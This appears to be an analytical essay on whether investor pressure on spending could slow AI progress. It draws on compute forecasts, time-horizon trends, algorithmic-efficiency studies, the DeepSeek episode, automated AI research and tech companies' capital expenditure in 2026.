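For their main forecast, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, which The Information had reported in September 2025. On these projections, OpenAI's compute would keep growing at about its old rate until around 2028 and more slowly after that. Models would then reach one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. It is longer because models reach that milestone later, so more of the progress towards it happens during the slow years.

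The forecast assumes that compute, not human or AI researchers, limits algorithmic progress. This rules out what its authors call a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster without needing more chips. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) casts doubt on the assumption. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, probably mostly because of AI's contribution to research. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) still thinks compute could become the bottleneck later.

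Time horizons have also grown faster than the forecast's baseline. In January, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 131 days since 2023, compared with 197 days over the whole period. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November and included much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information for a doubling time of about 3.6 months and reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

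At one doubling every seven months, the best models would have gone from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025 to 40 hours in early 2028. They reached 40 hours by November 2026. A working month, about 170 hours, is two more doublings away. At the current pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, models would reach it in mid-2027. If the doubling time immediately rose to 7.2 months, they would still reach it in early 2028. For the 2033 date to be right, the doubling time would have to rise to about three years, ten times what it is now.

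The forecast's dates are almost certainly wrong, but its central claim could still be right, because the expected slowdown in compute hasn't happened yet. OpenAI has also spent much faster than it planned to. Wong (2025), in *OpenAI says spending to rise to $115 billion through 2029*, reported the company's projection in the same month as the projection that Whitfill and colleagues used. At its second-quarter 2026 costs of about $19 billion, OpenAI would spend $115 billion in about six quarters. If only its operating loss is counted, reaching that total would take a little over two years. If OpenAI bought more compute than planned, the equations would predict faster progress.

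The faster spending also makes OpenAI more vulnerable. If it had kept to its 2025 plan, it would need less new money to keep its compute growing, and that growth would slow less if investors refused.

The newer measurements do undermine the derivation of a constant γ. Whitfill and colleagues inferred it from time horizons having grown at a constant rate, but that rate has since risen. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, gives another reason to doubt a fixed exchange rate between compute and task length. He reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. A model therefore needs much less improvement to extend its time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

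The longest measured horizons are also uncertain. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had then. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that plausible errors in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. At the current pace, a factor of 2.3 is a little over four months of progress, so an error of that size wouldn't be enough to support the 2033 date.

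Time horizons also mostly cover tasks that a computer can mark. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of their designs useful, though the newest models came closer than those of a year earlier. We can't use Whitfill and colleagues' equations to estimate how much a compute shortage would slow progress on such work.

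### Why investors might scale up in steps

Whitfill and colleagues derived the slowdown in compute growth from OpenAI's budget. In a separate 2025 essay, Epoch AI argued that compute growth would slow even if investors remained enthusiastic, because they don't know what returns to expect and have to wait longer and longer to find out.

The second phase of Colossus, a data centre built for Elon Musk's xAI, needed nearly $10 billion of hardware. A thousand times as much compute would cost about $10 trillion. An investor who was sure of the returns might pay for it all at once, but would lose an enormous sum if wrong. When Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for chips and data centres in early 2024, investors and chip makers reacted with disbelief. Epoch AI expects investors to pay for perhaps ten times more compute, see how much the resulting products earn, and only then decide whether to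 pay for the next tenfold increase.

Each step takes longer than the last because the developer has to build more of what it needs. These are Epoch's estimates of the lead time, which runs from planning a new model to releasing it:

| Developer's spending on compute | What the developer or its suppliers must do | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | About 6 months |
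| $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Build a very large data centre or a power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrade a chip factory | About 2 years |
| $300 billion | Build a new chip factory | 4–5 years |

As a rough rule, each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. If one tenfold step takes two years, the next three and the one after that four, compute grows by a factor of 3.2 a year during the first step, 2.2 during the second and 1.8 during the third. Growth slows this much even if investors approve every step.

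Epoch AI applied this to OpenAI, which then had over $15 billion worth of compute and was increasing it about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030, but with longer lead times it would reach that around 2035. Epoch AI conceded that training runs might keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two, since a developer can give training a larger share of its compute.

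The size of the effect is uncertain. Later in the essay, the extra lead time for each tenfold increase is eight months, not a year, and Epoch considers four months plausible. Some builders are also much faster than the estimates. xAI finished the first phase of Colossus in 122 days, although projects of that size usually take one to two years.

A bigger problem is that investors haven't waited for returns. By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic had signed contracts for hundreds of billions of dollars of computing, long before anyone could know what models trained on it would earn. Total installed chip capacity doesn't show a slowdown either. *AI in 2030* projected that the installed capacity of leading AI chips would grow 2.3 times a year. Subhani cites a more recent estimate of 3.3 times a year since 2022, although the two figures may count different chips.

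Investor cost discipline could still cause the behaviour Epoch described. An investor who insists on seeing returns from one data centre before paying for the next is scaling up in steps, and lead times determine how fast those steps can follow each other.

### What happens when funding stops rising

*Slowdown After 2028*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong in 2025, examines what would happen if developers could no longer increase their spending. It tracks the largest computer systems used to train a single model. The figures for 2026 and 2028 are projections.

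| Year | Chips in the system | Cost of the system | Computing speed (2022 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 | – | 1 |
| 2024 | 100,000 | $4–5 billion | 14 |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 | $22–28 billion | about 150 |
| 2028 | – | $140 billion | about 2,000 |

Computing speed in the table grows by a factor of about 3.55 a year. Cheaper computing accounts for a factor of only about 1.4, and the rest comes from higher spending. Two more years at this pace would bring the cost of a single system to $770 billion in 2030. The author thinks nobody will pay this unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then.

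If spending instead levels off at $140 billion, computing speed grows only as fast as computing gets cheaper. To see how much difference this makes, compare how long each rate takes to produce a 2,000-fold increase:

log 2,000 ÷ log 3.55 ≈ 6 years

log 2,000 ÷ log 1.4 ≈ 22.6 years

If investors refused to increase funding further, even without cutting it, developers would need until about 2050 to repeat what they had done between 2022 and 2028.

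Growth at 1.4 times a year is nearly four times slower than growth at 3.55 times. If the growth of time horizons slowed in proportion, as Whitfill and colleagues' equations imply, their doubling time would lengthen from 3.6 months to about 13.5 months. Going from one-month tasks to one-year tasks would then take about four years instead of 13 months.

Commenters on the post thought the slowdown would be smaller or come later. One estimated from the supply of chips that compute would still grow about 1.56-fold a year, since factories would keep expanding and chips improving. At that rate, a 2,000-fold increase takes about 17 years. The commenter also expected chip makers to lose some of their high profit margins when demand weakened. The author replied that even if chip makers gave up all the avoidable margin, it would save less than three of the 22 years.

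Another commenter pointed out that developers take time to learn how to use the compute they have. If growth in compute slowed greatly by 2029, progress might not look much slower until 2031 or 2032. The commenter also guessed that if companies stopped adding both compute and staff, the rate of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve. Anyone who judged investor pressure by the first year's models would therefore conclude too early that it had failed to slow progress.

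The post is out of date on one point, reinforcement learning. Its author doubted that it would create new abilities rather than just bring out those a model already had, but according to Newsroom America it has since driven gains in coding and mathematics. The author also expected developers to run out of natural text by about 2028. If progress slows around then, it will be hard to tell how much of the slowdown is due to less money.

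Whether funding stops rising depends on revenue. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue annualizes to about $67 billion, so a $140 billion system would cost about two years of revenue at that rate. If revenue doubles a few more times, Anthropic could easily afford that system, and perhaps the next one. The slowdown that *Slowdown After 2028* describes is most likely if revenue falls short of expectations, which is also when investors would most want to cut spending.

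### The internet after the crash of 2000

The reader who wrote to Todd thought that a crash would slow AI far more than the dot-com crash slowed the internet. In that crash, the Nasdaq share index lost more than three quarters of its value between March 2000 and October 2002, yet the number of internet users rose from roughly 400 million in 2000 to about a billion in 2005.

The internet could keep growing because telecoms companies had already borrowed heavily to lay optical fibre, and most of it was still unused. When companies such as WorldCom and Global Crossing went bankrupt, the cables stayed in the ground. New owners got them cheaply and charged less for using them, so millions of people could come online without another construction boom.

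The closest equivalent in AI is the number of people who use it. That number could also keep growing after a crash, since the models and many of the data centres would still exist. But somebody has to pay to develop a more capable model.

The most advanced network equipment is a fairer comparison with frontier AI. Around 2000, manufacturers were preparing to sell optical systems that carried 40 gigabits a second on a single channel, four times the speed of the best equipment in common use. Then telecoms companies stopped buying, and large networks did not adopt the faster systems widely until the second half of the decade. The crash delayed the internet's most advanced hardware by several years, even though ordinary use kept growing.

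AI may depend on continued investment more than the internet did. Fibre laid in 1999 still works, and engineers can increase its capacity by replacing the equipment at each end. AI chips become uncompetitive within several years, so a developer that stops buying them falls behind. But a crash could leave many chips idle, and a developer that still had money could rent them cheaply.

### When funders abandoned AI

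AI research has lost funding before. In 1966, a committee advising the US government concluded that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and most American funding for it ended. In 1973, the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a harsh review of AI for Britain's Science Research Council, which then cut its support. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, which had paid for much of the American work, also reduced its funding during the 1970s. People in the field later called such periods AI winters.

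Speech recognition is an example of how a funding cut can end research projects. DARPA spent about $15 million on it between 1971 and 1976. By the end, Carnegie Mellon University's Harpy system could recognise about a thousand words, which met the programme's main target. DARPA nevertheless declined to fund a follow-up and didn't return to speech on a similar scale until the mid-1980s. Many university projects ended, but IBM and Bell Labs continued with their own money, and IBM's statistical methods later became the basis of commercial speech recognition.

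Money returned in the early 1980s, when companies bought programs called expert systems, which applied rules collected from human specialists. Many ran on expensive computers made for the AI language Lisp. In 1987, the market for those machines collapsed as ordinary workstations became good enough to replace them. DARPA cut its AI spending sharply around the same time, and many AI companies closed over the following years.

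These cuts probably slowed AI, though it's hard to say by how much. Funders left partly because results had disappointed them, so progress had often slowed before the cuts. Researchers also had limited methods, and their computers were far too weak for much of what they wanted to do. More money would have kept more people working, but it might not have produced much better systems. Some of the most important work of the late 1980s, on neural networks, took place during an AI winter with fairly modest funding.

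The case for a slowdown is stronger now in one way, because researchers have a method that reliably improves when they spend more on it. In the 1970s and 1980s, they could also wait for better computers that other people were paying for. Businesses and households bought more and more computers throughout both AI winters, and the chips that made modern neural networks practical around 2012 were designed for video games. Today, AI provides most of Nvidia's revenue. A long cut in AI spending would leave chip makers with less money to develop better chips, so even the 1.4-fold yearly improvement that *Slowdown After 2028* assumes might not continue.

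## Whether cheaper training can replace larger budgets

If investors stop paying for more chips, a developer can still try to do more with each dollar. But the most dramatic figures on falling AI prices describe running a model that is already trained, and a lower price for running an old model doesn't fund the training of a new one. This limits the argument, often made, that cost discipline will make little difference because AI gets cheaper so quickly.

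### Three falling prices

Hardware gets cheaper slowly. A dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing for training each year, so a developer on a constant budget would wait almost nine years to afford ten times as much.

Algorithmic progress is quickly making it cheaper to train a model to a fixed level of capability, though estimates of the rate vary widely. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute required falls between 3-fold and 60-fold a year. A training run that needs 1,000 units of compute today would need about 333 in a year at the low end of that range and about 17 at the high end.

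Researchers estimate this progress indirectly, by working out how much capability should have risen from extra compute alone and attributing the rest to better methods. Epoch AI has warned that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions would change some estimates by almost a factor of ten, and that better data may explain most of the gains.

The estimates also cover different things. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists one of 3-fold a year for pretraining, and others of 3.5-fold and 10-fold for the whole process of building a model. The 60-fold estimate is for matching a level that another model has already reached. A developer can often do that cheaply by training a small model on a large model's answers, but somebody must first pay for the large model.

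Some gains can't compound for long. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that engineers spend a lot of effort tuning their software to a particular set of chips or size of model. They have to start again whenever the hardware changes, and each round of tuning can yield only limited gains.

Using a trained model gets cheaper at a rate few other products have matched. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Some scores get cheaper much faster than that. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell 750-fold within 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents. Earlier estimates varied widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated a fall of about 5- to 10-fold a year, and an earlier Epoch AI study found 9-fold to 900-fold, depending on the score.

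Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had also grown quickly, rising 4.6-fold in a year while the arithmetic capacity of AI chips rose 2.6-fold. Epoch's measure includes memory and the links between chips, as well as arithmetic speed. Most of the 4.6-fold increase came from buying more and faster chips rather than from a fall in price. The remaining factor of about 1.8 came from hardware that suits agents better than its arithmetic speed alone would suggest.

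Lower costs of serving customers could in principle pay for research, but much of the saving goes to the customers. The hypothetical developer with a $20 billion computing budget spent $8 billion of it on serving customers. If each answer cost 13 times less and customers wanted the same answers as before, serving them would cost about $0.6 billion. The developer would save about $7.4 billion, more than twice the $3 billion it would lose in a 15% budget cut. In practice, customers move to newer models that cost more to run, use cheap models far more, and expect lower prices when rivals' costs also fall.

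### Gains that appear only at scale

People who quote a yearly rate of improvement in training efficiency usually assume that a better method saves everyone the same share of compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They started from an earlier estimate that better methods had made pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and tried to identify the methods responsible.

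They first took a small Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and replaced its components with older versions, one at a time, to measure how much more compute the model then needed to predict text equally well. Most of the newer components saved less than half the compute. Together with the switch from the LSTM, the design that Transformers replaced, they cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Adding other researchers' estimates for methods the team hadn't tested brought the total to about 76, far below 22,000.

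Gundlach and colleagues then trained Transformers and LSTMs in a range of sizes. To reach a modest standard, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer. To reach a higher standard, it needed 29 times as much. The Transformer's advantage grows with scale, and when the team extended the trend to the training runs of 2023, most of the missing progress appeared:

| Source of the gain | Factor by which it cuts compute at 2023 scale |
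|---|---|
| Switching from LSTMs to Transformers | 352 |
| Balancing the size of the model and the amount of data | 3.7 |
| Improvements that work equally well at any scale | 2.6 |
| All together | about 3,360 |

The switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data account for 88% of the total efficiency gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. Developers with very little compute would have seen a much smaller gain, perhaps 20-fold over the period, which is less than they got from better hardware.

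The yearly rate of algorithmic progress therefore depends on the baseline and on how fast compute grows. If nobody invented anything from now on and developers simply trained larger Transformers every year, their methods would seem to improve by about 63% a year compared with an LSTM, because the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, but not at all compared with a standard Transformer. This kind of progress would stop if investors stopped the growth in compute. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, whatever their cause, may substantially slow algorithmic progress.

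The study's weak point is its extrapolation from small models. None had more than 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, while a large model today has hundreds of billions. A small error in the slope for LSTMs would change the factor of 352 considerably. The study also didn't test better data, and it stops at 2023, before reasoning models and large-scale reinforcement learning.

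However, the study may understate how much depends on scale. It counts mixture-of-experts, which uses only part of the model to process each word, as a fixed twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two other papers in which the gain grows with compute and reaches 7-fold or even 20-fold. Forethought also suspects that reinforcement learning works much better on large models, though nobody has measured this properly.

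### Methods invented on a few chips

A few months earlier, *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) had concluded nearly the opposite, that limits on compute alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress much. Barnett was interested in government caps, but the same question applies to limits set by investors.

Barnett listed 36 methods used to pretrain two openly published models, Llama 3 from Meta and DeepSeek-V3 from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. He found the paper that introduced each method and, where it gave enough detail, added up the compute used in all its reported experiments and recorded the hardware used. He then counted how many of the methods researchers could still have developed under a cap.

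Even strict compute caps would have allowed about half of the 36 methods. One cap was the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, and another was eight Nvidia H100 chips, which frontier developers use by the tens of thousands. Nine of the methods needed almost no training compute because they do the same calculation more efficiently, so researchers only had to check that the result was the same.

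The Transformer shows how both studies can be right. Its inventors trained all their models on a machine with eight chips, which together had less than a tenth of the capacity of one H100. Any cap that Barnett considered would have allowed this work. But a developer limited to that machine would have received only a small part of the benefit that Gundlach and colleagues measured, because getting the most out of the Transformer takes a great deal of compute.

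The two studies also weight methods differently. Barnett counts the Transformer as one of 36 methods, equal to a slightly better way of splitting text into pieces, while Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72% of the progress they could explain to it. A cap that allows half the methods might therefore allow nearly all of the progress or hardly any, depending on which methods it allows.

Gundlach and colleagues disagree with Barnett about whether researchers can recognise a good method without much compute. They argue that a method whose advantage grows with scale may look unremarkable in a small test, so researchers with few chips would discard it. Barnett counted only published experiments, and concedes that he missed failed attempts and much of the later work of checking that a method still helps in a large model. But he argues that people with less compute would use it more carefully, by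 running smaller tests and stopping the hopeless ones sooner.

Developers evidently think that large experiments are worth paying for. In 2024, OpenAI spent several billion dollars on research compute other than final training runs, even though a few chips would have been enough to invent half of Barnett's methods. Some of that money may have been wasted, but a company that believed small experiments were nearly as good would have had a strong reason to spend less.

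Barnett found that the compute used to develop new methods also grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding methods that needed almost none. If that continues, a typical new method in 2028 will take about 1,000 H100s to develop. A frontier developer could afford this even after a severe budget cut, though it could run fewer such projects at once. Investor pressure is therefore likely to reduce how many ideas a developer can try at full scale and how much it gains from the ones that work, but it is unlikely to stop the developer from inventing new methods.

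### A frozen budget in three cases

To see how much this disagreement matters, suppose that a developer's compute and its algorithmic gain have both been tripling every year. Its effective compute has therefore been growing 9-fold a year. Investors then freeze the budget. What happens next depends on *d*, the share of the growth in the algorithmic gain that came from having more compute:

yearly growth in effective compute = c × 3^(1−d) × c^d

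Here c is the yearly growth factor for the compute the developer can buy. Before the freeze, c was 3 and the formula gives 9 for any d. If the frozen budget buys the same compute every year, c falls to 1. If chips keep getting cheaper at the usual rate, c is 1.3.

In the table, speed is the growth of effective compute on a logarithmic scale, as a percentage of its growth before the freeze.

| Algorithmic progress is | Growth with the same compute each year | Speed | Growth with chips getting cheaper | Speed |
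|---|---|---|---|---|
| independent of compute (d = 0) | 3.0-fold | 50% | 3.9-fold | 62% |
| half dependent (d = 0.5) | 1.7-fold | 25% | 2.6-fold | 43% |
| wholly dependent (d = 1) | none | 0% | 1.7-fold | 24% |

Progress slows by more than a third even in the case most favourable to the idea that efficiency can replace money. In the least favourable case, it keeps about a quarter of its speed, provided chips keep getting cheaper. If time horizons grow in proportion to effective compute, their doubling time would lengthen from 3.6 months to about 8.4 months in the half-dependent case with cheaper chips.

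The percentages depend on how fast methods were improving before the freeze. Suppose a developer's compute stops growing and its rate of algorithmic progress halves as a result. If algorithmic gains had been growing 10-fold a year instead of 3-fold, the developer would keep 34% of its earlier speed instead of 25%.

In a June 2026 forum discussion, one participant guessed that about half of algorithmic progress, perhaps a bit more, comes from hardware growth. Without that growth, he thought, AI progress would continue at about a quarter of its speed. This matches the half-dependent case with the same compute each year.

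Someone who helped build a forecasting model of AI research reported that, in the model, AI fully automates coding in 2030 if compute for training and experiments keeps growing. If that growth stops at the start of 2027, the date moves to 2039, making the wait from 2027 about four times as long. If it stops at the start of 2029, the date moves only to March 2031, a delay of about a year.

Timing matters so much because developers keep the chips they already have, and the loss builds up gradually. In the model, about 70% of the growth in research effort comes from experimental compute, so the eventual loss is large. But a developer already close to a milestone may reach it before the loss has much effect. Investors who want to slow a particular capability by withholding money have to start years before it arrives.

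Forethought offers another check on the half-dependent case. Using somewhat different figures from the work of Gundlach and colleagues, it estimates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months while compute grew, and would have doubled about every 13 months, close to half as fast, at a small, fixed amount of compute. But nearly all the progress in the slower case comes from the Transformer. Without another invention as important, efficiency at a fixed scale would double far less often than every 13 months.

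The same evidence is also consistent with a more optimistic forecast, in which researchers keep finding large gains for some time after budgets stop growing. If each increase in compute makes new kinds of methods worth looking for, researchers may have barely begun to explore what today's compute allows. Nobody can estimate from past data how large those gains would be, because earlier researchers had far less compute.

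### Followers catch up and leaders move on

In 2023, Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown described two consequences of cheaper training in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. More developers can afford to reach a given level of capability (the *access effect*), and each developer can reach a higher level on the same budget (the *performance effect*). Cheaper training therefore spreads existing capabilities without removing the advantage of the biggest spenders.

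Suppose a leader can spend $1 billion on a training run and a follower can spend $100 million, while training efficiency triples every year. After about two years and one month, the follower can train a model as good as the leader's present one. But by then the leader's $1 billion also buys ten times as much effective compute as it does now, so the leader still has ten times as much as the follower.

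If investors halve the leader's budget, a cut of half a billion dollars, its advantage falls from tenfold to fivefold, and it needs about eight months of efficiency gains to recover. That delay is modest for a cut of this size, which is why people who believe in steady algorithmic progress don't expect cost discipline to slow capability much.

If the best methods need scale, cheaper training would have to deliver more to replace larger budgets. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the findings of Gundlach's team as training efficiency improving about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. At those rates, a tenfold lead in compute grows to an effective lead of about 28-fold in two years. A real lead would grow by less, because the small models in that comparison are far smaller than anything a serious competitor would train. But a leader that had to shrink its training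 runs would lose part of the benefit of methods it had already invented, as well as the compute.

Investors could also ask a developer to return its efficiency gains as cash, but the access effect makes this a poor business plan. A developer whose training methods have become three times as efficient can match last year's model for a third of the price and return the savings to shareholders. But once followers, including those that give their models away, can match that model too, few customers will pay much for it. To keep its profit margins, the developer has to offer something that followers can't yet afford to train, which usually means spending the savings on a better model.

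### DeepSeek in January 2025

Cheap training has already frightened investors once. DeepSeek, owned by a Chinese hedge fund, released its V3 model in December 2024. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model built on V3 that did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on many tests.

According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek V3's final training run took 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. DeepSeek valued this time at $2 an hour, or about $5.6 million in total. Meta had used 30.84 million GPU-hours on H100s, 11 times as many, to train Llama 3.1 405B.

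According to DeepSeek's own report, the $5.6 million that many people took to be the price of a frontier model covered only V3's final training run and excluded earlier research and experiments. The figure also excluded salaries and the further training that turned V3 into R1, and it assumed that DeepSeek rented its chips. If final runs made up the same share of DeepSeek's research compute as of OpenAI's in 2024, compute alone would have cost DeepSeek nearly $60 million.

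That month, Anthropic's Amodei wrote that DeepSeek's result was roughly in line with the existing trend in costs. He said his company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, trained most of a year earlier, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. He had an obvious interest in playing down a competitor, but the numbers are plausible. If compute requirements fall 3- to 10-fold a year, a developer should be able to match a $30 million training run a year later for $3 million to $10 million.

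On Monday 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17%. The company lost nearly $600 billion of market value, more than any US company had ever lost in a day. Sellers reasoned that if a good model needed so few chips, the hyperscalers would buy fewer of them. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, predicted the opposite, citing the Jevons paradox, which is named after an economist who observed in the 1860s that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal.

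The hyperscalers' budgets supported Nadella's view. Meta had announced its plan three days before the fall and did not cut it afterwards, and Alphabet and Amazon announced theirs in early February. All three then spent more than they had planned. The table gives capital expenditure in billions of dollars.

| Company | 2024 | Plan for 2025 in early 2025 | Spent in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 53 | 75 | 91 |
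| Amazon | 83 | about 100 | 131 |
| Meta | 39 | 60–65 | 72 |

Cheaper training made AI companies want more chips, at least when they had the money to buy them, because each dollar of compute now produced a better model. This is evidence against the idea that companies will choose to spend less as training becomes more efficient. But nobody cut their funding in 2025, so we can't tell from that year how well they would manage with less money.

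DeepSeek was short of advanced chips because of US export controls, and its founder had said that chips worried him more than money. It still got within a few months of the leaders, an impressive result for efficiency, but it was matching models that already existed. According to Epoch AI, the innovations that helped DeepSeek most also work best at large scale, so a company with more chips could copy them from DeepSeek's published reports and gain at least as much.

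### AI systems that do the research

A developer might not need a larger budget if its models could do the research themselves, because it could then improve its methods faster without hiring anyone or buying more chips. Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would keep speeding up with no growth in staff or compute. They call this *self-sustaining acceleration*.

A more capable model makes research more productive. More productive research leads to better methods, and with better methods the next model is more capable still. Progress speeds up by itself if the gains grow each time round this loop, which happens when three numbers multiply to more than 1:

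return to research × extra research per unit of capability × extra capability from better methods > 1

Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at about 1, because research effort and the efficiency of methods had each been roughly tripling every year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The third number is about 6.5 on this index, which means that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points (6.5 × ln 2). For the three numbers to multiply to at least 1, each extra point would have to make research at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%, more productive.

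The best available estimate is lower, at about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Over roughly that period, AI went from giving engineers no clear benefit to making them four times as productive, by Anthropic staff's estimate, which is equivalent to compounding a 9% gain 16 times. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff probably overestimated the benefit, so the true figure may be even lower.

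But the result is sensitive to the rate of algorithmic progress, which researchers dispute. If methods improve 10-fold a year instead of 3-fold, and everything else stays the same, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7% a point, which the 9% estimate exceeds. If AI has only doubled researchers' productivity, the most that technical workers reported in one METR survey, the gain is about 4% a point, which is below the threshold in both cases. The average also hides a rising trend, since recent models have helped researchers much more than early ones did. So a developer on a frozen budget may not slow down, even though the central estimate implies that it would.

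AI researchers would still need chips for their experiments. If the best methods work only at large scale, they would also need chips to benefit from what they found. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case:

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

Suppose A is the quality of the methods, T is training compute, and capability is 100 when both are 10. If AI researchers double A to 20 while T stays at 10, capability is still 100. It rises to 400 only if the developer doubles its compute as well. Few people think AI works quite like this, but to the extent that it does, even a brilliant automated researcher with a fixed budget would produce methods that nobody could afford to use.

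The researcher could respond by looking for different methods. Developers may have found so many methods that suit large models because they expected to train large models. A developer that knew its compute would stay fixed would look for ways to make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do. Cunningham and colleagues think rapid improvement might still be possible this way. Nobody knows how much there is to find, because the companies with the most researchers have had little reason to look.

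Current AI agents also stop finding improvements sooner than people do. METR asked agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model on which human enthusiasts compete. The agents found the easy improvements cheaply, but made almost no further progress after a few thousand dollars of computing per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements, at a cost of about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed.

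Automated research also costs money. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled roughly every month. OpenAI said in July 2026 that internal coding's share of its research compute had grown 100-fold in six months. A developer with a growing budget can add this use to its other work, but on a frozen budget the agents take chips away from experiments. A 13-fold yearly fall in the price of running models will help, but it can't offset monthly doubling, which multiplies use about 4,000-fold in a year.

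Barnett notes that a model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but can run on a handful. A company that can't afford a bigger training run could instead use its existing training chips to run thousands of copies of its best model as researchers. Whether this would be a good use of the chips depends on how soon the copies stop producing new ideas.

More capable models also earn more revenue from customers, which pays for more compute, which helps to train better models. Cunningham and colleagues point out that developers' budgets have depended largely on outside investment, so investors who lose patience can break this loop unless revenue replaces their funding. That shift may have begun at Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against revenue of $16.8 billion. Revenue could already cover that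 spending, but the spending is growing about fourfold a year, and revenue would have to keep up.

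## How AI developers responded to investor pressure in autumn 2026

In autumn 2026, Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta were on course for more than $720 billion of capital expenditure that year, nearly three times the 2024 total (Chang, 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*). Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) puts the total closer to $750 billion. The four companies spent $207 billion in the third quarter, up from $113 billion in the same quarter of 2025.

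Investors had worried about these sums since the summer, and in October they started selling. The Nasdaq index reached a record on 6 October and ended the month 7.8% below it (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*).

This is the best test so far of whether investors can make AI companies spend less, but it is a mild one, since the same index lost more than three quarters of its value in the dot-com crash. The test is also hard to interpret because the third-quarter results published in late October cover July to September, before the falls. A company that bought fewer chips than expected in August wasn't reacting to the October falls, though it may have been reacting to investor complaints in July.

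### Alphabet's third quarter

Alphabet had the worst week of the four. It reported on 28 October that its capital expenditure had more than doubled in a year, to $51.4 billion, and its shares fell about 13% the next day. Its operations had brought in $42.3 billion, so its free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion. Rijo (2026) reports in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* that Alphabet sold $28.7 billion of bonds and $12.4 billion of new shares during the quarter. Together these raised more than four times the shortfall.

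Some of the gap may be temporary. During the quarter, $17.4 billion of Alphabet's cash went into working capital, which includes unsold stock and bills that customers haven't paid. Without that, free cash flow would have been positive, at about $8 billion. But Alphabet has to spend another $63–73 billion in the fourth quarter to meet its plan for the year. Its operations have brought in about $42 billion a quarter in 2026, so at that rate it will need at least $20 billion from savings or investors.

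Investors had more than one reason to sell Alphabet shares. Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled, to $30.7 billion, but search revenue grew only 12%, below the 15% analysts had expected. *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) quotes a fund manager who blamed the sell-off on "everything else" apart from the cloud business, and an independent analyst who thought the market was punishing Alphabet for paying for AI with its shareholders' money.

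An investor who dislikes the new shares wants Alphabet to spend less. An investor who fears that AI is taking users away from Google's search engine might want it to spend more, because the best defence is to own the AI those users switch to. Alphabet's managers can't tell from a 13% fall which of these investors they are hearing from.

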